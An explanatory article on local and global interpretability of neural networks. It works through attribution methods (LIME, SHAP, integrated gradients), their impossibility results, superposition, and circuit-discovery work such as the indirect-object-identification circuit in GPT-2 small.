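# Global and Local Interpretability of Neural Networks, and What Mechanistic Interpretability Has Achieved on Each

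## What local and global interpretability mean

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a model arrives at its outputs. Ordinary software rarely needs this kind of research because programmers wrote its rules and can look them up. A neural network instead computes its outputs through a long chain of arithmetic, and an automatic training process sets the constants, called weights. A large language model has billions of weights, and although anyone with a copy of the model can print them all, explaining what they mean is much harder.

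A local explanation gives the reason for a network's output on one input, such as why it rejected a particular loan application or continued a sentence with a particular word. A global explanation describes what the network, or some part of it, does on every input. People who rely on a model usually care about inputs that nobody has tried yet. Only a global explanation would guarantee anything about those inputs, but it is far harder to get for all but very small networks.

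### Origins of the two terms

Both terms come from the machine-learning literature of the 2010s. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that "interpretability" had no agreed technical meaning and categorized the things researchers meant by it, including local explanation. Since it was hard to describe the full mapping that a neural network had learned, some researchers asked only what the output depended on near a given input. A popular tool was the saliency map, which takes the gradient of the output with respect to the input (how much the output would change if each pixel changed a little) and highlights the pixels that matter most. Lipton warned that the map is only a local explanation, because changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. A linear model has the same coefficients for every input, so they describe a global relationship.

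A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined both terms in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Global interpretability means knowing what patterns are present in general, such as the key features governing galaxy formation. Local interpretability means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as a rejected loan application. They hypothesized, without testing it, that scientists and people looking for bias may need global interpretability, while someone who has to justify a single decision needs local interpretability. They also wrote that, for a complex task, nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail. This concern fits the global side, because explaining failures already seen does little to shorten that list.

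A decision tree, which makes a prediction by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, illustrates the difference between global and local interpretability. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) point out in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that a person can understand a small tree as a whole, which gives them a global explanation of every prediction it makes. A large tree is too much to understand at once, but if it is not too deep, the questions along one path from root to leaf explain any single prediction. For example, a full tree twenty questions deep has about a million leaves, but each prediction takes only twenty answers.

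In the tree, the local explanation is exact because the path is how the model reached its prediction. A neural network has no such path, since every input passes through the same layers and weights, so researchers have to construct an explanation afterwards. Dasgupta and colleagues observe that these explanations are typically local, though some also cover nearby inputs.

### A worked example

Take a network with a single neuron and two inputs:

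f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When each input is either 0 or 1, the neuron computes a logical AND. If both inputs are 1, the sum inside the brackets is 1, so the output is 1. Otherwise, the output is 0.

Gradients give local explanations. At the point (1, 1), the sum inside the brackets is positive and ReLU leaves it unchanged, so a small increase in either input raises the output by the same amount, and the gradient is (1, 1). At (0, 0), the sum is −1 and ReLU returns zero. A small change to either input leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is (0, 0). The first gradient makes both inputs look important and the second makes both look irrelevant, and each is correct where it applies. The global explanation is the formula, which is the same at both points.

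The gradient is (1, 1) wherever x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, and (0, 0) wherever the sum is less than 1. But you can't tell from a gradient alone where its region ends. Someone who had only the gradient at the input (0, 0) might conclude that the inputs do nothing, even though raising both to 1 switches the neuron on. Similarly, f has the same output and gradient at (1, 1) as x₁ + x₂ − 1, so knowing those two values isn't enough to distinguish the functions, which differ at (0, 0), where f gives 0 and the sum gives −1.

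In the other direction, the formula gives the gradient at every point except on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where the function has a kink. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, states the general rule that an explanation faithful to the model globally is also faithful locally, but local faithfulness does not imply global faithfulness, since what matters around one input may not matter overall.

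Local explanations also need not be unique. Suppose every input is either 0 or 1, and an explanation must name a set of inputs whose values are enough to determine the output. At (0, 0), x₁ = 0 is enough by itself, because the output is then 0 whatever x₂ is. The same is true of x₂ = 0, so two researchers can explain this output differently and both be correct. Across all inputs, only the full pair always determines the output. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), a study of how much computation various explanations require, proves more generally that global explanations of this type are unique, while there can be exponentially many local ones.

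An average over many inputs is yet another kind of description. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1), half of them fall on each side of the line, and the average gradient is (0.5, 0.5), although no input in the square has that gradient. If the inputs instead cluster near (1, 1), the average becomes (1, 1), even though the neuron has not changed. Many authors call such averages global. In the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, Molnar defines global methods as those that describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset. Average behaviour is useful to know, especially for debugging, but it is a weaker claim than a description that holds in every context, and it depends on the dataset.

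### How many inputs, and how much of the network

The formula above covered every input and also the entire network, but only because the network was one neuron. In a larger network these are separate matters, and people often run them together. A claim can hold for one input, for the inputs of one task, or for all inputs. It can also concern one unit, a circuit (a group of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation), or the whole network. For a language model, whose input is a stretch of text called a prompt, the combinations look like this:

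| | One prompt | The prompts of one task | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | Why this neuron was active here | What the neuron contributes when the model adds numbers | Everything that activates the neuron, and its effect each time |
| A circuit | The main steps behind this answer | The steps common to all addition problems | What the circuit computes wherever it is active |
| The whole network | Every step behind this answer | Everything the network does in order to add | A complete account of the network |

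The left-hand column is local and the right-hand column is global. Much research falls between the two, and calling it either local or global hides what the researchers tested. The rows show how much of the network a finding involves, which is separate from whether it is local or global. A finding about a single neuron can be fully global, and a finding that involves every layer can hold for only one prompt.

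Molnar separates these levels in *Scope of Interpretability*, a section of an earlier edition of his textbook, and is pessimistic about understanding a whole model at once. He argues that any model with more than a handful of parameters probably exceeds a person's short-term memory, and that even a linear model with five inputs is impossible to picture. In practice, people look at parts of the model, but knowing what one part does on all inputs is not enough to tell you what it is for. For example, a linear model that predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms may give the number of rooms a negative weight. The weight is the same for every house, so it is a global fact about the model, but it makes sense only alongside the weight for floor area, since larger houses tend to have more rooms.

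Specialists do not all use "local" and "global" in the same way. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, a paper on language models, uses "local" for circuits that account for an intermediate feature, in contrast to end-to-end circuits that account for the model's output, so the word describes how much of the network a circuit spans. It is clearer to use "local" and "global" for the range of inputs and to state the part of the network separately.

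A global claim about even a single unit takes a lot of work to support. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that seemed to detect curves, and gave seven arguments that they do. Among other things, they generated images that excite the neurons as strongly as possible, rotated natural images to see when the neurons stopped responding, worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, and then set weights by hand to the same pattern and got similar behaviour. Although this is about as thorough as such work gets, they wrote that they could not fully exclude some rare second kind of image that also activates the neurons. Testing more inputs makes a global claim more probable, but cannot prove it when there are this many possible images.

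### The parts of a transformer

Most recent research concerns language models, nearly all of which are transformers, a type of network that predicts the next piece of a text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the description of the transformer that interpretability researchers now tend to use.

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which is a running total. Every later layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. The stream has one vector at each token position, with a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token in its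 vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to be the next token.

The layers between the start and the end alternate between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one token position to another. The model computes a head's attention pattern, which determines the positions the head draws on, anew for each prompt. What the head does to the information it moves depends only on its weights.

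An MLP layer works on each position separately and consists of neurons much like the one in the worked example. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a function such as ReLU, and adds a multiple of a fixed vector back into the stream. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so many components must pass information through relatively few dimensions. Because they add their outputs to the stream, one can calculate the fixed connection between any two of them, called a virtual weight, by multiplying their weights.

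The weights are the same for every prompt, but the attention patterns and active neurons change from one prompt to the next. This difference causes almost every difficulty in getting from a local explanation to a global one.

### What "mechanistic" adds

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in a series of articles on vision models. Most interpretability research on images at the time used saliency maps, and doubts about them were growing. Olah wanted a name that distinguished the study of circuits from that work.

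The use of the word "mechanistic" has since spread well beyond that. In the narrow technical sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside the network, which means showing how some intermediate quantities cause others on the way from input to output. Researchers usually test this by intervening on a component's activation, either removing it (ablation) or replacing it with the activation from another input (patching), and observing how the output changes. This sense excludes studies that only compare inputs with outputs. It also excludes studies that only find a correlation between an activation and a property of the text, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

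Some researchers want an even stricter definition, under which an explanation must cover the complete causal path from input to output. Others call any study of a model's internals mechanistic. Two other uses depend more on who does the research than on its methods. "Mechanistic" can mean any research from the community that grew up around Olah's work and AI safety, or it can mean interpretability research in general, especially on language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the confusion to a split between that community and an older one in language processing, which had been pursuing similar aims for years.

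Their main example is the induction head. Given the sequence A B A B A, a language model can predict B because certain attention heads attend to the token that followed an earlier A. This is a mechanistic explanation in the narrow sense, but only a fragment of one in the stricter sense, since it leaves out how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from the attended token to the prediction.

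None of these definitions specifies how many inputs an explanation has to cover, so a mechanistic finding can be as local as a saliency map. For example, a careful intervention on one prompt can establish a cause for that prompt only. "Mechanistic" and "global" are easy to confuse because people who care about one tend to want the other too.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and this makes a network harder to describe globally than locally. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle resemblance between these and concluded that there was none. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neuroscientists call the same phenomenon in brains mixed selectivity. The ambiguity may do little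 harm when you study a single image, because you can see whether a cat or a car activated the neuron. A global description has to hold for all images, so it can't rely on that check. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, too many for anyone to consider one at a time. The problem is worse in large language models than in vision models, because language models seem to have few neurons with one clear meaning.

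The leading proposal for why this happens is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A feature here is a meaningful unit of the computation, such as "this is a cat face", and it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular mixture of neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions it can hold at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Because the angles are not exact, features interfere with one another, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too. The network can tolerate this interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two features that share neurons then seldom occur together.

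Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network gave each of the two most important its own dimension and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features, arranged as two pairs of opposites. An active feature produces a negative value on its opposite, which the ReLU sets to zero. The two interfere only when both are active, which happens on 4% of inputs if the features are independent and each is present a fifth of the time. At 90% sparsity, the network kept all five features, arranged as a pentagon. If the five directions have equal length, a fully active feature registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours, and because this value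 is positive, a ReLU alone does not remove the interference.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this clearly in networks built for the purpose, but they said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks. A 2024 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, also notes that research on superposition often uses simplified models. Superposition is a hypothesis about the cause of polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons. It may explain only some polysemanticity, and how much is still in dispute.

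### Reading a network like a program

Much of this research is motivated by the hope of eventually reading a network as one reads a computer program. Elhage and colleagues compared the field to reverse engineering, in which a programmer works back from the machine code of a finished program to source code that people can read. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the network's parameters to the compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah adds that a neuron, or a combination of neurons that represents a feature, is roughly a variable, and that the activations of a layer are like the program's state. Olah also notes that the analogy breaks down because training produces the parameters directly, without anything like source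 code in between. Unlike reverse engineers of ordinary software, who know that someone once wrote the source code they are looking for, interpretability researchers do not know that a short, readable version of a network exists.

Source code is a global description because it specifies what the program does with any input, including inputs that nobody has run. A 2026 note from Anthropic, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, states the goal of global interpretability in the same terms, as a context-independent description of the network's computation. It calls the weights the most natural place to look for this description, since a weight describes the direct effect of one unit on another wherever both appear. In the one-neuron network, the weights 1 and 1 and the constant −1 fully describe the computation. In a language model, polysemantic neurons make the weights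 harder to interpret. Replacing these neurons with cleaner features does not remove every obstacle, because the connections between features still have to share the narrow residual stream.

A single prompt is much easier to follow, because the attention patterns are fixed, most features are inactive, and a researcher can trace what remains. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simplified copy of the model built for one prompt. It compares the copy to a Taylor approximation, a simple function that matches a complicated one near one point and becomes less accurate farther away. The gradients in the worked example were approximations of this kind, and they were correct but did not contain the formula.

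Suppose a researcher runs a model on the sequence A B A B A, ablates an attention head and sees the logit for B fall. The head caused part of the prediction, but it could be a head that always promotes B, one that copies the second token of any text, or one that copies whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token. All three would promote B on this prompt. On C D E C, the first would still promote B while the other two would promote D, and a further prompt, X C D E C, would separate those two. Each new prompt rules something out, but a researcher has to think of it first. Any component that was inactive on all of these prompts would also go undetected, though it may matter on the next one.

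## Scoring the inputs behind one output

An older way to explain a single output, called attribution, is to score each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, by how much it contributed to that output. Attribution treats the network as a function and doesn't examine its attention heads or neurons. Saliency maps are one example. Outside mechanistic interpretability, many people still mean attribution when they say "local explanation". In papers on attribution, "features" usually means the parts of the input, not the features inside a network.

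### LIME

LIME can explain any classifier because it only needs to run the model and record its outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* sets out the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts removed. In an image, this means greying out patches.
3. Run the model f on every copy.
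4. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input x. The weight shrinks as more parts go missing, and the user chooses the width σ.
5. Fit a linear model g with only a few non-zero coefficients, by minimising the weighted error Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))².

LIME explains a prediction with the coefficients of a linear model fitted to the classifier's behavior near that input. In a test on simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, LIME found more than 90% of those words.

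LIME's result depends on σ, which controls how much distant samples count. Take XOR, a function of two inputs that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. To explain the output of 0 at (1, 1), LIME would evaluate the function at all four possible inputs. If all four have equal weight, the best linear fit is a constant 0.5, so both coefficients are 0. If σ is so small that (0, 0) hardly counts, the best fit is 2 − x₁ − x₂, so both coefficients are −1. The −1 correctly describes the effect of removing either input alone. The 0 is also correct as an average over all four cases, but someone who saw only the zeros would probably conclude that the inputs don't matter.

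### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights were a matter of guesswork and derived a replacement from game theory. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a formula for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. To score input i, you add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the output changes when i is added. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, so people usually estimate the scores from a sample.

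Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one score per input, only SHAP has three properties. The scores add up to the output (counting from a base value), a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs. SHAP can still give different scores for the same output, depending on what replaces a "missing" input, since a network has to receive some value for every input. SHAP usually replaces missing inputs with values from the data, and often treats the inputs as independent when they are not. Another option is a single fixed baseline, such as a black image.

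For XOR at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding x₂ then lowers it back to 0. In the other order, x₂ gets the +1 and x₁ the −1. Averaged over both orders, each input scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0, although changing either one would flip the output. Lundberg and Lee also showed that SHAP is a version of LIME with particular weights, which force the linear model to be exact at the full input and at the baseline. These weights remove the need to choose σ, but for XOR they give the less informative of LIME's two answers.

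### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients use the network's derivatives instead of removing inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted to fix a defect of plain gradients, which they illustrated with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 its output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero because the function has already flattened out. Their method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

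IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

Integrated gradients scores always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input, as SHAP's do, but the two methods can divide that change differently. Suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. Moving from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 3) raises the output by 1. Integrated gradients give all of that change to x₁, while Shapley values give half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that certain axioms single out integrated gradients, but others found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn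 (2023) supplied sets of axioms that do single out the method in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

### Turning local scores into global ones

A few well-chosen local explanations can expose a problem with the whole model. *Why Should I Trust You?* reports an experiment with a deliberately bad classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

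The same paper proposed SP-LIME to choose which cases a person should look at. It explains every case in a dataset and gives each input part j a global importance Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|), where Wᵢⱼ is the part's coefficient in case i. It then repeatedly picks the case that adds the most importance not yet covered. This greedy procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Users chose the better of two classifiers more often with these cases than with random ones. The selection can only cover behaviour that occurs in the dataset and that LIME's explanations capture.

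A more common approach is to average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset. For XOR with baseline (0, 0), this gives:

| Input | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute score | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The function (x₁ + x₂)/2 has the same average scores as XOR. Each of its inputs scores 0.5 on the two rows where that input equals 1, and 0 on the other two. The averages therefore don't distinguish the two functions, even though changing one input reverses the other's effect in XOR and leaves it unchanged in (x₁ + x₂)/2. Using all four rows as the baseline instead of (0, 0) does not help, because every score becomes 0.25 or −0.25 for both functions.

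Averages also hide rare effects. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, computed SHAP values for a model that predicted mortality from 79 measurements of 14,407 people. Some medical tests had low average importance but strongly affected the predictions for a few people, because an average combines how large an effect is with how common it is. They recommended plotting every person's score instead of the average. They also split each score into a main effect and interactions with other inputs. For XOR at (1, 1), this splits each zero into a main effect of 1 and an interaction of −1, showing the cancellation. Any average of local measurements can hide effects in the same way, including the averaged Jacobians that some researchers use to read a language model's activations.

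An input can have an average SHAP score of exactly zero and still affect the function's output. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed an example in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. Their data lie on a ring in two dimensions, and the first input scores zero at every point of the ring although the function clearly depends on it. This is possible because SHAP combines values from different data points, and many of these combinations fall off the ring, where the function can take whatever values make the scores cancel. They proved that shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the scores fixes this, so that a small average does mean the input has little effect.

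### Tests and impossibility results

Attributions are difficult to check when nobody knows the right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. In one test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. In another, they replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradients changed considerably, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps after the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores changed almost immediately, but a person could still make out the bird in the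 map and might have taken the map for a real explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Failing the test is therefore a reason for caution about a method, but not proof that it is useless on every task.

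Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). For a sufficiently flexible class of models, no rule based on an input's score is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether slightly increasing that input would raise or lower the output. The theorem covers scores from every method that is complete (the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output) and linear (if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function). SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

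The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function farther away, towards the baseline, to give the score any desired value. Two models can therefore have the same score even though one rises near the input and the other falls. XOR, extended to fractional inputs as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, shows a similar mismatch. At (1, 1) the gradient is (−1, −1), so increasing either input lowers the output, but SHAP and integrated gradients both give each input a score of zero.

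This is a worst-case result, so it might not hold for the networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested that on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images no method was much better than guessing. They advise deciding on the exact question and then querying the model directly. For example, they calculated that if the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell whether ten pixels of a watermark affect an output. The test would raise no false alarms and find over 90% of real effects.

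Inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as height in centimetres and height in inches, create another obstacle. Training may then produce equally good models that rely on different inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, in this case, no ranking of the inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across the models and complete. If one model relies more on centimetres and another on inches, a ranking must contradict one of the models, change between them, or leave the two inputs unranked.

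### Language models

A word's effect on the output depends heavily on the other words, so scoring each word separately loses a lot of information. In "Her acting never fails to impress", SHAP and LIME give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the two words are positive only together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) scores combinations of inputs. Earlier methods that did this could handle about 20 inputs, and SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It describes the output as a sum of XOR-like functions of which words are present, so an XOR of inputs needs only a constant and one such term. SPEX predicted the output for randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than separate word scores did.

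Attributions for language models are also difficult to test. A common test is to remove the high-scoring words and see how much the output changes. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the output may change simply because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises the same objection to masking words. It adds that gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, whereas people want to know the effect of replacing whole words.

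Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found another flaw in one popular test, which kept more words for methods whose scores were higher on average. On film reviews, it kept about 80 words for random scores and about 18 for integrated gradients, and the random scores did better. They then tested eight methods on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, keeping the same expected number of words for every method. All eight beat random scores on average when the high-scoring words were kept. When those words were removed instead, the averages for one of the models ranged from 0.490 to 0.520, with random scores and integrated gradients both at 0.499. Most methods had an advantage only when more than half the words remained. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this was because the models need context or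 because the scores put the top words in the wrong order.

Other results are more encouraging, at least for finding which words to look at. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 mistakes by language models on four benchmarks. For each mistake, it masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong output. This worked in all 60 cases with two methods that pass the output's score back through the network layer by layer, but not always with a gradient method. This shows that the chosen tokens affected the mistakes, but not how.

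A language model's output also depends on the words it has already generated, so part of the prompt's influence on an answer passes through those words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces this influence back through the generated tokens. On two 8-billion-parameter models, this method was more faithful than scoring the prompt directly in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. For a model whose answers vary from run to run, *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that SHAP's guarantees hold if the model's answer for each set of inputs is stored and reused.

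### The computation in between

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed the interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses. They required that two networks with the same outputs on every input get the same scores, even if the networks work differently inside. This requirement is reasonable for finding which inputs mattered, but it means the scores cannot reveal the mechanism. Applying the same methods to units inside the network does not automatically solve this problem. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), SHAP scores for 116 learned features correlated only weakly (0.26 to 0.28) with how strongly changing a feature affected the output, and not detectably with the direction of the effect.

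Consider two small networks that both compute XOR when the inputs are 0 or 1:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

At (1, 1), both neurons in g are inactive. Both neurons in h are active, but their contributions cancel out, since 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. With the baseline (0, 0), SHAP runs the networks only on zeros and ones, so it gives g and h identical scores on all four inputs in the table. But at (0.5, 0.5), g outputs 0 and h outputs 1. The outputs differ because the neurons in g compare the two inputs, while those in h add them.

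## Circuits for a task and whether they hold across prompts

Researchers who analyse circuits study the computation that attribution leaves out. In a language model, they usually study one task at a time, using many prompts that require it. The circuit they find explains the model's behaviour on more than one prompt, but only a small part of what the model does overall.

### From a behaviour to a circuit

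Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the workflow that many of these studies follow. It goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a behaviour, write prompts that produce it, and pick a number that measures it. One group gave GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". They measured how much more probability the model gave to endings above 17 than to the rest.
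2. Write contrasting prompts that are as similar as possible but don't produce the behaviour. In this example, the group used start years ending in 01, which rule out almost no endings.
3. Divide the model into nodes, such as attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge from each node to every later node that can read its output from the residual stream.
4. Patch activations from the contrasting prompts into the original ones, and discard the edges that barely change the measurement.
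5. Run the remaining circuit without the rest of the model and check that it still produces the behaviour. This is a test of faithfulness.

The result of patching depends on the contrast. The AND neuron from the earlier worked example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows this. If the original input is (1, 1) and the contrasting one is (0, 0), patching either x₁ or x₂ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both seem essential. If the original is (0, 0) and the contrasting one is (1, 1), patching either x₁ or x₂ alone leaves the output at 0, so neither seems to matter.

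### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The standard example of a task circuit is the one for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In GPT-2 small, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name averaged 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely. The model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. For contrast, they used the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

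GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from its output using path patching, which changes what one head sends to a chosen receiver but not what it sends to other heads. This separates a head's direct effect on the receiver from effects that pass through other heads.

Wang and colleagues began with the logits as the receiver. Three heads in the last few layers mattered most for the correct answer. These name mover heads attend mainly to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy it to the output. They then looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", and found four heads in earlier layers. These S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") use information from the second "John" to reduce the name movers' attention to that name. Further back, they found heads that detect the repetition. Some of these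 attend from the second "John" to the first, and others are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John".

Together, the heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The full circuit has 26 heads, including two "negative name movers" that lower the logit of the names they attend to. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They found eight of these backup heads.

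### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit alone by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over contrasting prompts from the same template. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so a high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is complete.

They therefore also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and compared what was left. The two stayed similar when the removed heads were random or made up a whole class, such as all the name movers. But a search for the sets of heads whose removal made the two differ most found some that left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model must have other ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

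Averaging within a template also limits what the circuit explains. It removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps everything the template's prompts have in common, including that a name comes next. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small chooses between the names, but not how it determines that it should output a name. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP layers intact, and when they removed every MLP layer after the first, the model could not do the task.

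Still, the circuit led to a correct prediction about prompts outside the original family. If the model works by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the mention of John's gift, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of "John" instead did not cause a similar increase. They acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary" on these prompts, which their explanation does not cover.

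### Automating the search

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated the pruning step with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the output and goes back through the model one edge at a time. It temporarily replaces the activation on an edge with the one from the contrasting prompt, and removes the edge for good if

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

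Here G is the full model, H is the circuit so far, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The user chooses the threshold τ. On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

However, ACDC is sensitive to its settings. Conmy and colleagues also tried it on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. It did poorly when it replaced activations with those from contrasting inputs, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

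ACDC is also slow because it has to run the model again for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate based on gradients. Their method, edge attribution patching, gives each edge the score

(e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

where e is the edge's activation on the original prompt, e′ is its activation on the contrasting prompt, and L is the measurement. They average the scores over many pairs of prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute scores. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge for a pair of prompts.

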